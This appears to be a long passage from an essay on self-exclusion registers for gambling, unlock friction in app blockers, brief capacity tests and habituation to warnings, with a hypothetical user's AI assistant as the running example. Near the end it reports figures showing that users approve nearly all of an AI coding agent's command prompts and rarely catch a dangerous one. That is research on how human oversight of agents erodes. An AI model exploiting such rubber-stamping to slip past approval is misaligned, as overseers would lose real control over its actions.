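| Australia, BetStop | 3 months to a lifetime | After 3 months, even from a lifetime ban | Register operator | Discuss the decision with a counsellor, psychologist or GP, make a statutory declaration, wait 7 days | Yes |
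| Massachusetts, casinos (2022) | 1, 3 or 5 years | End of the chosen term | Agent of the state's Gaming Commission | Complete an exit interview | No |
| Ontario, casinos (2016) | 6 months, 12 months or indefinite | After 6 months, or 12 for a 12-month ban | Gaming site | Apply in writing, complete a tutorial, attend a meeting at least 30 days later | No |

BetStop oddly exempts people who have been on the register before from its three-month minimum. They can cancel at any time, although they still have to see a professional and make the declaration. People who have already gone back to gambling once and then banned themselves again can therefore leave soonest. Eccles recommends applying the minimum to everyone.

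If Dana had banned herself from gambling instead of alcohol, none of these schemes would release her on day 40, or check whether she was having a lapse or had changed her mind after a week's thought. Feinberg could accept this if her decision to give up the right to revoke the ban had been fully voluntary. But Eccles observes that many people register at a vulnerable time, and that users value how quick it is. According to Gamstop's *History*, the identity check takes only a few minutes. So someone can irrevocably give up legal online betting for five years while vulnerable.

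The harder a ban is to leave, the more careful the check at the start should be, as with Dana's vow. A minimum of three or six months is still easy to defend, since the person loses only a pastime for a short while. A five-year minimum is harder to defend, unless the register's staff ask the person a week into the ban whether they still want it.

### What the conditions find out

A **waiting period** guards against requests made in a temporary state, such as drunkenness, anger or a craving. BetStop waits seven days and Ontario at least 30. Finland, according to Kraus and colleagues, lifts an indefinite ban three months after the person asks. None of these waits requires anyone to judge the gambler's state of mind.

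A waiting period shows whether someone still wants to return only if the operator finds out what they want at the end of it. In Ontario, the gambler has to attend a meeting after the 30-day wait, and so decides a second time. BetStop's operator must take applicants off the register unless they withdraw their application within a week. Someone who applied in a weak moment and then tried to forget about it would be let back in, although the operator could have sent a single message on day seven asking whether they still wanted to leave.

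In most schemes, compulsory **counselling** doesn't test whether the gambler's decision is voluntary. BetStop requires gamblers to discuss the decision with a professional and declare that they have done so, but the professional doesn't have to approve. Victoria asks for written evidence, which shows that the gambler went but not what the counsellor thought. The conversation may still help, since a counsellor can correct a mistake or notice that someone is desperate. Campaigners against gambling harm told Eccles that leaving BetStop is too easy, especially now that people can make the declaration online. Eccles recommends considering stronger proof of the conversation, though this would not be better evidence that the decision is voluntary.

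Swiss gambling bans have no end date, but gamblers may apply to lift a voluntary one after three months (Lischer, Schwarz and colleagues, *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System*, 2023). They must complete an assessment with a qualified treatment provider, which could reveal whether they are choosing clearly. They must also prove that they have no debts and can afford to gamble. This second condition doesn't test whether the choice is voluntary, because a rich compulsive gambler could meet it while a calm, well-informed person with debts would not. The condition may protect families and creditors, in which case it needs no paternalist defence, but as a way of protecting the gambler it is hard paternalism.

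The most common condition for return is effort. A German has to write to an authority, a Briton has to make a phone call, and a gambler in Massachusetts has to sit through an interview. These steps mostly show how much somebody wants to return, which is a poor guide to whether the wish is voluntary. A person with an overwhelming urge may make every call and fill in every form, while somebody who would enjoy one bet a year on a horse race may not bother. Effort helps mainly by taking time and by moving the decision to office hours, since Gamstop's phone line, for example, is closed at 23:40. Gamstop's staff also ask about the decision, though this is closer to a question than to a test of whether it is voluntary. Gamstop's *My exclusion has expired How do I remove it* gives the reason for the call as making sure "you're comfortable with the decision you're taking".

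The schemes also differ in what happens if the gambler does nothing. BetStop's bans end on the chosen date, and according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, BetStop notifies gamblers beforehand and offers to extend the ban. Gamstop sends no notice, according to its *How will I know when my exclusion period has expired*, and the ban continues until the gambler acts. Once a BetStop ban ends, a bookmaker can make the first move, because the law no longer stops betting firms from advertising to people who have left the register. Eccles reports that one firm emailed gambling promotions to about 170 customers shortly after their bans ended. He wants firms to wait until former registrants ask for marketing.

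Whoever decides whether a gambler can return may also have something to gain. In Victoria and Ontario, the industry or the gaming site handles requests to return. In Germany, the provider that had imposed the ban made the decision until 2021, when a public authority took over. Meyer cites research on German casinos in which people with gambling problems accounted for about 60 per cent of turnover, so a casino may be judging whether one of its best customers is ready to come back. This conflict of interest matters less at BetStop, whose operator has no discretion.

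BetStop, a self-exclusion register, lets people name up to five supporters. It notifies them if the person tries to cancel early, and the seven-day wait before release gives them time to ring the person. They can't veto the release. In research for the regulator, 70 per cent of those who had named a supporter found it helpful, but only about one in ten active users has named one. Among those who knew about the option and didn't use it, 45 per cent said that gambling was a private matter to deal with themselves. People with a supporter cancel less often, though they may have been more determined from the start.

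### A lesson before re-entry

From May 2016, people who wanted to return to Ontario's casinos had to complete an interactive video tutorial before they could book their meeting. The tutorial takes 20 to 30 minutes. It explains how the games work, how to limit harm and where to find counselling, and it checks what gamblers know with a quiz that gives feedback. Turner and colleagues compared 131 people who came back through the old procedure in the year before the change with 104 who had to take the tutorial.

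They surveyed both groups at reinstatement and again 6 and 12 months later, using the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a questionnaire on which a score of 8 or more indicates severe problems. The average scores of the 130 people who answered at least one later survey were:

| | No tutorial (73 people) | Tutorial (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| During the ban | 4.8 | 6.4 |
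| 6 months after returning | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| 12 months after returning | 6.7 | 7.6 |

The tutorial made no significant difference to these scores, or to how often people gambled, how much they wanted to gamble, what they knew or whether they sought help. Over the year, 30 per cent of the tutorial group and 25 per cent of the others sought help or banned themselves again, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

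The study could have missed a small benefit. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the groups, about half the participants dropped out, and gaps in one follow-up survey were filled with data from the other. At six months, 72 per cent of the tutorial group and 60 per cent of the others had lower scores than before their ban. Turner and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 543 people to detect this difference reliably. By 12 months, the difference had disappeared.

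The most likely explanation is that ignorance wasn't the main problem. People who had not taken the tutorial already answered 80 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly. Turner and colleagues also doubt that information alone can prevent a relapse, and suggest brief counselling or mindfulness training instead. A video about alcohol units and the liver would probably also just delay Dana by half an hour.

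### Gambling after the ban

The results for both Ontario groups after they returned were more encouraging. A year later, two thirds had lower problem scores than before their ban, and the share with severe problems had fallen from 66 to 39 per cent. They gambled more after coming back, but less than before the ban, and about a fifth banned themselves again during the year.

These figures don't show that the bans caused the improvement, because the study had no comparison group of similar gamblers who never signed up. People tend to ban themselves when their problems are at their worst, and many would have improved somewhat anyway. Still, the study is evidence against the assumption that people who are let back in usually end up with gambling problems as bad as before the ban.

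The gaming sites could not easily have predicted who would do well after returning. Gamblers' scores before the ban explained only 15 per cent of the variation in scores a year after the return, and scores during the ban explained only 13 per cent. At reinstatement, gamblers rated their control over their gambling at about 68 out of 100 on average, but these ratings were at most weakly related to how serious their problems had been. After they had gambled again for some months, the average rating fell below 60, and people who felt in control tended to have fewer problems. It would therefore be more useful to ask people again a month after release, when they have recent experience to judge from, than to rely on their answer at reinstatement.

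Lischer and colleagues surveyed customers of Swiss casinos three times at six-month intervals. Of the 242 who answered every time, 33 had a ban throughout, 76 had one for part of the period and 133 never had one. On a 20-point scale of gambling problems, the average score fell from 5.0 to 2.8 among those banned throughout, but only from 2.6 to 2.3 among those with a shorter ban. They conclude that gamblers should have to wait six months, rather than three, before they can apply to return. This is weak support for a longer minimum, because the group banned throughout was small and started with worse problems, so its scores had further to fall. The people who left early had also first satisfied the Swiss conditions for leaving.

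Many people go in and out of self-exclusion. In the Swiss survey, 62.6 per cent of the excluded gamblers had at least one ban lifted. Kraus and colleagues report that 13 per cent of participants in Massachusetts left when their term expired, and a third of those later signed up again. Australia's regulator told Eccles that people who come on and off the register after three months are suffering significant harm. Lischer and colleagues suspect that some people use repeated short bans to regulate their gambling, and advise against restricting such bans. Both could be right about different people. One gambler may take three months off every winter because he knows his habits, while another may leave whenever the urge returns and sign up again when he runs out of money. Their records would look the same, so a holder that wants to treat them differently has to ask them why they come and go.

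Even a firm refusal to lift a ban doesn't always stop someone from gambling. In the last Swiss survey, 30 per cent of the people with a continuous ban were gambling on unlicensed foreign sites, and only 12 per cent had stopped gambling. A gambler who can't get back into the licensed casinos may end up somewhere with no exclusion register and no supporters to notify.

### Banning oneself "for the rest of my life"

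The gamblers interviewed in Germany for *We are not the ones to blame* (Kraus, Bickl and colleagues, 2023) wanted bans that were both stricter and easier to leave. The study covered 12 people with gambling problems, nine of whom had an active ban, and staff of casinos and gambling halls. The interviews took place in 2018 and 2019, when providers still decided whether to lift a ban. To return to a gambling hall, a person needed a clearance certificate, but no binding rules defined an adequate one.

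Two of the gamblers, Carl and Rainer, first argued for one-year bans, saying that a manageable length makes it easier to sign up. Both then called for unlimited bans. Carl said that after a year he would certainly not be cured. Rainer recalled that whenever he wanted to stop he was "very radical" and might have said "for the rest of my life". Others preferred a choice of lengths, or a minimum of more than a year. Several wanted bans to continue until the gambler applied to end them. They also accepted conditions such as proof of treatment or individual advice, as long as people could realistically meet them.

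Rainer's memory supports two opposite conclusions. A scheme should perhaps let people act on their resolve in such moments, because it won't last. But a vow made then, like one made during a hangover, may not be fully voluntary, so perhaps the scheme shouldn't take its length too literally. On the Australian register, 38 per cent of registrants chose a lifetime ban, and the operator reports that people with longer terms are more likely to cancel early. This is only weak evidence for caution, because longer terms also leave more time to cancel.

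Carl wanted a ban with no end date, but he also said that he didn't want to rule out lifting it. These wishes are compatible, because an indefinite ban that can be lifted protects someone who drifts or forgets and still lets out someone who has changed their mind. Germany now offers roughly this, and 60 per cent of the bans on its register were indefinite in May 2023.

The staff disagreed about how long bans should last. Casino managers wanted different lengths for different people and opposed unlimited bans, so that nobody would think they could never return. Some gambling-hall employees wanted irrevocable bans for addicted customers, because they believed such people never recover. The Ontario results suggest this belief is too pessimistic. The managers' view is more plausible, but their employers profit when customers return.

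### The price of a hard exit

The gamblers and casino managers in the German study agreed that very high barriers to leaving a scheme discourage people from signing up. If they are right, stricter exit rules protect those who join but reduce how many do. Few people join as it is. Kraus and colleagues' comparison of seven jurisdictions cites an estimate that only 5 in 100 Germans with a current gambling disorder were on the register in 2020.

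The growth of OASIS is only weak evidence for this, because most of it probably came from the register covering more kinds of gambling. Germany simplified release in July 2021, and the number of exclusions Meyer reports rose from 46,948 in 2020 to 303,876 in 2024. He notes that easier lifting has been cited as one reason. But the same reform extended the register to gambling halls and most legal online gambling. In casinos, which the earlier system already covered, the number rose by only about a fifth, and for lotteries it hardly changed. These two figures may understate the effect of easier release, since some people who would once have banned themselves at a casino may now do it elsewhere.

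The interviews are only modest evidence too. Most of the gamblers had come through addiction services in Bavaria, so they had already sought help, and the sample probably missed people who never signed up because leaving was hard. Gamblers also face more basic obstacles to signing up. One German gambler said an employee had tried to talk him out of a ban. For *Are Casinos Responsive To Customers Accessing Information about Self-Exclusion?*, Gunnigle, Morelli and colleagues (2025) had researchers pose as customers and phone casinos near Memphis. Staff could explain in general terms what self-exclusion was in only 7 of 12 calls.

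A stricter exit could do more harm than good even if it put only a few people off signing up. About 2 per cent of BetStop's users have cancelled early. If tougher proof had stopped all of them but put off 3 per cent of the people who signed up, it would have left more people without a ban than it kept in one. Those put off would have had no protection, whereas most of the early leavers had at least three months. But the early leavers may be the people in most danger, and a ban that is hard to undo may attract gamblers like Rainer. It is unclear how many people tougher proof would put off, so Eccles is right to recommend only that the government consider requiring it.

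Online gambling sites in Germany must also offer a much lighter tool, a "panic button" that bans the user for 24 hours. People pressed it 546,213 times in 2024, though many of those presses may come from the same people. A day's ban does little for someone who gambles every week, but it covers the hours in which a lapse is most likely, and users can return without applying.

Dana's assistant faces the same trade-off on day 1. If it told her that leaving would require a counsellor's letter, she might accept that for the alcohol, though many people wouldn't. Hardly anyone would set up a video limit on those terms. The assistant should therefore tell her, before she agrees to anything, how she can leave. Apps that block websites and games also have to choose how hard it is to leave, and they mostly add a delay of seconds or minutes.

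## What does making it harder to unlock a blocked app do?

Unlock friction is the delay, effort or extra steps that a tool puts before lifting a block the user set. Someone who adds Instagram to a block list has made a commitment, and each time she taps the icon she is asking for a small release from it. Designers can put more or less in her way:

1. Dismissible warning: a message appears when she reaches her limit, and she can tap it away.
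2. Forced pause: she waits a few seconds before the app opens.
3. Typing task: she copies out a string of digits or a sentence.
4. Delayed override: she can lift the block, but only after some minutes, or from the next day.
5. Full lockout: she can't lift the block until it ends.

There is little evidence on the stronger designs. Of the 32 studies reviewed in *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse*, five used friction and four blocked or removed something. Researchers have also measured different outcomes, such as how much people used the apps, how often they went ahead anyway, whether they kept the tool and whether they approved of it afterwards. A tool can do well on one outcome and badly on another.

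### Weak warnings and strict locks

Warnings can reduce the time people spend in apps. In *MyTime*, 23 people used a tool that reminded them of their goals, and over two weeks they spent 21 per cent less time in the apps they considered a poor use of time. Another app, Wellspent, fills the screen with a message when users reach a limit they set themselves. In a randomised trial, it reduced the time people spent in their most problematic social media apps. However, *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports no significant improvement in problematic use of those apps, or in people's confidence that they could manage it.

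Warnings are also easy to ignore. Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *SwitchTube*, cite Apple's Screen Time, which lets users tap "Ignore Limit". The program Freedom, by contrast, can block websites with no way to override it. Lukoff and colleagues note that stricter tools generally cut screen time more, but often frustrate people until they abandon them. The tool GoalKeeper locked people out of their phones for longer and longer periods once they exceeded a time goal. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *GoalKeeper*, found that its restrictive versions caused more frustration and pressure, mainly because people needed their phones for such different things.

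### Fewer openings, but not always less time

Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *LocknType*, tested how much effort it takes to put people off. Their 40 participants had an average age of 23 and wanted to use their phones less. After a week of normal use, they spent two weeks in which opening a listed browser, social media app or entertainment app brought up one of three tasks at random:

| Task | Average time | Right first time | Openings given up |
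|---|---|---|---|
| Press OK | 1.9 seconds | 100% | 13.1% |
| Type 10 digits | 7.2 seconds | 77.1% | 27.4% |
| Type 30 digits | over 17 seconds | 45.1% | 47.5% |

Participants couldn't remove an app from the block list, because people in a pilot study had done so to avoid the digit task. Others in the pilot had closed and reopened an app hoping for a shorter string of digits, so the researchers kept the same task in place for an hour.

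People opened the blocked apps half as often as before, but the average visit grew from 84 to 158 seconds. As a result, they spent only 8 per cent less time in those apps, a difference that could be chance. Time in their other apps rose by about a third. When people gave up on an unlocking task, they switched the phone off about a quarter of the time and otherwise opened something else, most often a messaging app. The tasks therefore helped people who wanted to check their phones less often, but not those who wanted to spend less time on them.

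When users open an app they have listed in the app one sec, they see a breathing animation, which lasts six seconds by default, and then buttons to continue or turn back. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 people for six weeks. They turned back 36 per cent of the time, and by the end they were also trying to open the apps 37 per cent less often than in the first week. Together, these effects reduced actual openings by 57 per cent. Participants also said they were more satisfied with how they used the apps.

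To find out which part worked, the same researchers ran an online experiment in which 500 people could watch social media videos. The offer to turn back had the strongest effect. The delay also helped, but a message encouraging people to think did not. The six-week figures may overstate the app's effect, because they compare users with their own first week, and people tend to install such an app when their habits bother them most. TIME reports that Riedel releases the app's new versions, so he also has a stake in the results.

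### Waiting for minutes or until tomorrow

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested delayed overrides in an experiment with 1,933 people (*Digital Addiction*, 2022). Some of them could set a daily time limit for each app on their phones. Once they reached a limit, they could "snooze" it, but usually had to wait before using the app again. Any change to the limit itself took effect the next day. People who could set limits used social media substantially less.

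The rule about the next day may matter more than the wait. Suppose that an hour of videos is worth 20 to Dana, a rested morning is worth 50, and she discounts both by the formula from the discussion of addiction, with *k* at 0.2 per hour. At 23:40 the morning is eight hours away and worth 50 / (1 + 0.2 × 8), or about 19, so she watches. After a 15-minute wait, the morning is worth 19.6 and the videos are again worth 20, so she still watches. The wait helps only if something else changes in the meantime, for example if she falls asleep. But if she is deciding about tomorrow's limit, the videos are 24 hours away and worth about 3.4, and the morning after is worth about 6.8, so she keeps the limit.

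### Tools that people loosen or leave

A few weeks of data can't show whether a friction keeps working. *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,039 people who already used one sec, with an average of 13.4 weeks of records. Riedel also co-wrote this study. Over time, users tried to open the apps less often, but when they did try, they also turned back less often. Overall, they went ahead in 67 per cent of attempts.

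People may have turned back less often for either of two reasons. One user reported opening apps "on purpose" by then, and so almost always continuing. Another had grown so used to the wait that it hardly stopped them any more, an example of habituation (see the next section). Only the first user was getting what they wanted from the tool, but the records would look the same for both.

About 27 per cent of users had at least one gap of two days or more, which Haliburton and colleagues count as a break from the tool. Openings rose sharply in the hours before a break, and breaks were most likely to start on a Friday. Some of these people may have planned a weekend off, others may have given up after a bad evening, and some may not have opened the apps. The study provides little evidence of how many people abandon one sec altogether, because the researchers recruited participants through a banner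 inside the app, which people who had deleted it would not have seen.

Kovacs and colleagues examined the records of more than 8,000 users of HabitLab, a tool for spending less time online. Lukoff and colleagues report that these users tended to start with demanding settings and gradually move to easier ones, while still expecting to return to the harder ones. Haliburton and colleagues say the findings cast doubt on whether they do. People setting up a commitment may therefore overestimate how much friction they will put up with.

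### Changing the commitment instead of breaking it

Part of the problem is that blocks are crude, since a time limit treats a lesson and a prank video alike. Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 American YouTube users, who named 817 changes they wanted to make. Only 37 per cent of these were about watching less, while 51 per cent were about watching more or less of a particular kind of video.

Lukoff and colleagues then built three versions of a video app and had 46 people use each for a week. Explore showed endless recommendations and played the next video automatically. Focus opened with a search bar and left out autoplay and related videos. Switch let people move between the two whenever they liked. After using the app, participants rated the session from 1 to 7. The typical (median) results were:

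| | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes in the app per week | 117 | 145 | 107 |
| Felt in control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfied | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Fitted personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

People rated Focus above Explore on all three questions, although they spent more time in it. Ranking the three versions by minutes alone would have put Focus last. Switch had no unlock friction, and people still rated it at least as highly as Focus. Many used it to search for a particular video first and look at recommendations afterwards. But everyone used Switch last, so some of its advantage may come from practice. The app's recommendations were also not personalised, which probably made Explore less tempting than YouTube.

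An AI system can also check whether what someone is doing fits their plan. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which users type what they intend to do and answer a couple of clarifying questions. Every two seconds, a language model compares the screen with that intention. If they don't match, the user gets a polite notification, which they can dismiss. Before building the tool, the researchers interviewed computer users, one of whom had switched off a blocker to study English on YouTube and then got distracted.

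Over three weeks, 22 people tried this assistant, a simple reminder of their intention, and a version that only recorded what they did. Off-task activity made up 10.4 per cent of the total with the assistant and 16.6 per cent with the reminder, and people felt that they kept closer to their intentions with the assistant. A language model also estimated these percentages, so mistakes about what counts as a distraction could affect both the notifications and the results. On test recordings, the assistant's judgements were right 87.8 per cent of the time.

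Such a tool can detect that Dana has stopped writing her report and started a film, but not whether she drifted into the film or decided that the report could wait. If it notifies her by mistake, she can dismiss the notification with a tap, whereas a lockout triggered by the same mistake would hold her to a plan she had sensibly dropped.

### A pause or a price

An obstacle can stop someone by making her want something less, or by taking more time and effort than the thing is worth to her. Let *v* be how much Dana wants to watch when she taps the icon, *v′* how much she wants to after the obstacle has delayed her, and *c* the time and effort it takes her to get past it. She goes ahead if *v′* is greater than *c*.

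- The obstacle works as a pause if *v* was above zero and *v′* is not. She has thought again and no longer wants to watch, even if it cost her nothing.
- It works as a price if *v′* is still above zero but no greater than *c*. She wants to watch as before, but not enough to go to the trouble.

Having to type digits to open an app can make people reconsider, or it can deter them from a use they had already chosen. Kim and colleagues heard about both from participants. One had picked up the phone without thinking, saw the task and wondered, "what was I thinking? I don't need this right now." The task gave this person, who had hardly made a choice at all, a chance to make one. Another was watching television with their mother and wanted to look up a celebrity's age, but mistyped the digits and gave up. That choice was harmless and voluntary, and the task made it too much trouble. The researchers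 counted both as discouraged uses.

So a fall in use doesn't show that the prevented choices were nonvoluntary. If a library charged for every loan, people would borrow fewer books, including books they had thought carefully about. The length of the digit string also had a far larger effect on whether people gave up than the kind of app did, although people often use browsers for work and study. One would expect this if typing the digits, like a library charge, discouraged carefully considered choices as well as careless ones.

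Making an app harder to unlock also stops the wrong people. One participant said that when they felt depressed, they would unlock the phone even if it meant typing 30 digits. A powerful mood can make a choice less voluntary, so a soft paternalist might want to examine that choice, but the task let it through. The same task stopped someone from looking up a celebrity's age. The burden falls mainly on those who go ahead. The average participant made 657 openings in two weeks, and typing 30 digits for each would take over three hours.

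The economists Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, and in a later brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), they recommend policies that help people act on their long-run preferences. Their evidence is that people choose less screen time in advance than in the moment. This shows that an earlier wish conflicts with a later one, but not that the later choice was impaired, since a weak-willed choice can be voluntary.

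Friction is most likely to work as a pause when the person hasn't really decided yet, or when the wish is brief. It should also be short, take little effort and end with an easy way to turn back. The strong effect of one sec's offer to turn back fits this, though a button that makes turning back easier also steers people a little. Giving people something to think about may help too. In a ten-week study of 54 people, *Typeout*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2022) found that typing a sentence of self-affirmation, a reminder of what matters to them, reduced app use more than typing meaningless text or just seeing the sentence. If only effort mattered, the meaningless text should have worked as well, provided it took as long to type.

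Making a typing task longer mostly adds effort, since copying digits takes up the attention that people would need to reconsider. Longer waits are harder to classify. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) treats mandatory waiting periods as soft paternalism and limits on risky behaviour as hard paternalism. That is right unless the wait lasts longer than the person's desire, as a night's delay would with Dana's videos, because the wait then works as a limit. In the paper's survey experiment, people who made rules for others tended to add waiting periods to strict limits instead of replacing the limits.

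### Dana's 30 minutes

Dana may open the video app at 23:40 out of habit, while brushing her teeth. A pause of a few seconds, followed by her own reason for the limit and a choice between stopping and carrying on, would make her notice this. If she really wants to watch, it would barely delay her.

Making her type thirty digits would be a poor substitute. She would be tired, and most people in the experiment made a mistake on their first try even without being tired. On an ordinary evening she might give up a harmless half-hour of watching that she had every right to, or open a different app. On her worst evenings she would type the digits. Her choice to watch is easily voluntary enough, so soft paternalism gives the assistant no reason to make the app harder to unlock.

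Dana may still want an obstacle that makes watching a nuisance, because she knows that a short pause never stops her. In that case her instruction justifies requiring the digits, and the assistant should offer them when she sets the limit, not add them later because she keeps watching. A rule that delays changes until the next day also needs an explicit instruction, because it is a Ulysses contract that lasts a day.

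Even then, a rule she chose for entertainment shouldn't keep her from a video on how to turn off the water when a pipe bursts. People who piloted the typing task asked the researchers to leave out messaging and email for much the same reason. The assistant could ask what she wants to watch and take her word for it. If she keeps overriding the limit, it could also ask her one weekend morning whether 30 minutes is still right, because a limit she breaks every evening may have been too low from the start.

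## Can a brief check detect an impaired choice, or do people click through it?

A release check is useful only if the assistant can learn something about Dana's state of mind from her answer. It can't if an impaired person can answer the question as well as a clear-headed one, or if Dana has seen the question so often that she taps "yes" without reading it.

### What a short capacity test measures

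Doctors and researchers already have some short tests of decision-making capacity. In the University of California, San Diego Brief Assessment of Capacity to Consent (UBACC), a researcher describes a medical study to someone and asks ten questions about it, usually in under five minutes. According to *Patient reported measures of informed consent for clinical trials*, a systematic review, four questions test whether the person understands the study, five test whether they appreciate what it means for them, and one tests how they reason about joining. For example, the researcher asks whether the person has to take part if they don't want to. Each answer scores 0 to 2, for a maximum of 20.

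Jeste and colleagues (2007), in *A new brief instrument for assessing decisional capacity for clinical research*, tried the UBACC on 127 outpatients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder and 30 healthy people. *Promoting successful participation of people living with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias* reports that scores above 14.5 were 89 per cent sensitive and 100 per cent specific for capacity, meaning that 89 per cent of the people with capacity scored above 14.5 and nobody without it did. The 100 per cent figure may be too high to rely on, since Jeste and colleagues call the test's specificity only "acceptable". They designed the test for screening, so a low score is a reason to explain the study again or assess the person more thoroughly, and doesn't show by itself that they can't decide.

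The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T) takes longer, at 15 to 20 minutes. A trained examiner tells a patient about an illness and its possible treatments, and asks questions about them. It was the most frequently used measure in *Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging* (2025). *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* gives the maximum scores as 6 for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice. The manual gives no total score or pass mark, so clinicians must decide how much ability is enough.

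Trained assessors can agree very closely on the scores. For *Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time*, psychiatrists jointly interviewed patients in a secure hospital, using the MacCAT-T and a related test of fitness to stand trial. Their Cohen's kappa was above 0.946, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, one consultant interviewed each of 39 patients and two others rated the recording. These methods test whether assessors judge the same answers alike, but not whether the patient would give the same answers the next morning, which matters more when someone may be drunk or craving a drink.

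Dana would probably score well on either test if it were adapted to ask about her 90 days. When she is sober and rested, she can explain the commitment, the risks of drinking and her reasons, whether she is having a lapse or has changed her mind. The tests can't distinguish the two because their designers wanted to measure whether people can decide, not whether a decision fits an earlier one. A strong craving might not lower her score either. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, a literature review, criticizes the MacCAT-T for measuring mainly intellectual abilities and neglecting the role of emotions in decisions.

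Such questions could still catch someone too drunk or confused to follow what is happening. The assistant could ask Dana what she told it to refuse, until when, and what might happen if she drank tonight. If she couldn't say, the assistant would have evidence of impairment that doesn't depend on her wanting wine, as Feinberg requires. It should then explain again or look more closely, as the UBACC's designers recommend for low scorers.

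### What software can infer

An assistant that receives only text has to go by the message, the time, and what Dana has done before.

Dana's message is most informative when she volunteers the facts, such as that she has already had four glasses. Her typing is a much weaker clue. An unusual number of mistakes could mean that she has been drinking, or that she is on a bus or has cold hands. A tidy message doesn't show that she is sober, because phones correct spelling.

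A language model can judge some things about a user quite well, such as whether the activity on a screen matches a stated intention, as in the tool that Choi and colleagues tested. People can check that judgment by watching a recording of the screen. Nobody can observe Dana's state of mind in the same way, so a company that built a detector of impaired choices would struggle to find out how often it was wrong.

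The hour may give the assistant a reason to check, as Feinberg's argument about statistics allows, but it shows nothing about Dana in particular.

Dana's own history is better evidence, provided the assistant has asked her about her requests afterwards. Suppose she has asked for release on six late evenings, and on five of the following mornings said she still wanted to finish the 90 days. Her seventh late request is then probably a lapse, though it may still be voluntary. An assistant that released her each time and never asked again would have a log of six requests and six releases, with no record of whether she still wanted to finish.

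### How quickly people stop reading

Even a well-chosen question won't help detect an impaired choice if Dana doesn't read it. People pay less and less attention to a prompt they see repeatedly, an effect called habituation. The best evidence about it comes from computer security, where people see the same few warnings for years.

Attention to a repeated warning starts to fade almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues showed security warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in visual areas of the brain dropped sharply the second time they saw a warning, and kept falling after that. Warnings whose appearance varied held people's attention better.

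Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed people for longer. In a laboratory experiment, participants saw 260 warnings a day for five days. Their attention fell during each day and recovered only partly overnight. To test whether people also stop obeying warnings, the researchers set up an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, such as letting an app delete their photos or charge their credit card.

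The 102 students in the analysis saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. At the start, they rejected 87 per cent of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. After three weeks, the rejection rate was 55 per cent among students whose warnings always looked the same and 76 per cent among those whose warnings changed among 16 designs. Students were also more likely to reject a risky app after a day or more without warnings.

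Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, and Vance and colleagues acknowledge that some may have concluded the warnings were false alarms. That would be as serious a problem for a release check as habituation. If Dana taps through the question several times and nothing bad happens, she has little reason to read it the next time.

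People don't ignore every warning, however. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million security warnings that users of two web browsers had seen in 2013. The table gives the share that users clicked through to reach the site anyway:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
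| The browser can't confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Warnings about malicious software and fake sites are almost always right, but identity warnings are often false alarms caused by honest sites that set up their security certificates badly. Chrome repeated an identity warning on every visit, while Firefox by default remembered that the user had accepted the site. Akhawe and Felt suspect that this repetition contributes to the gap in click-through rates between the browsers, though they list other possible reasons. Chrome users clicked through the most common kind of identity warning 81.8 per cent of the time, and did so faster than for rarer kinds. Of all Chrome users who clicked through an identity warning, 47 per cent did so within 1.5 seconds.

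A familiar look can have a similar effect. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool different versions of a consent box. People tended to accept without thinking when the box resembled a software licence agreement. They consented less often when the request was polite or the buttons made clear that they had a choice. People would therefore answer a release check with the usual "OK" and "Cancel" buttons out of habit.

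AI agents that act on a person's behalf now ask for approval very often. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can ask its user before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. That could mean that most of the commands are safe, but 62 per cent of users have also switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" on a type of command.

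Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, and those with long sessions may have been tired as well as habituated. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts with an automatic check, but the decline fits what the independent experiments found.

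Someone who clicks through a release check may still be making the right choice. The researchers could count errors because the students knew which permissions to refuse and the testers' command was plainly dangerous. If Dana has thought about moderation all week, she may tap "yes, I'm sure" within a second and be right. Her quick answer is evidence of inattention only if the assistant doesn't know that she has already thought it through.

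### How much a worn-out check is worth

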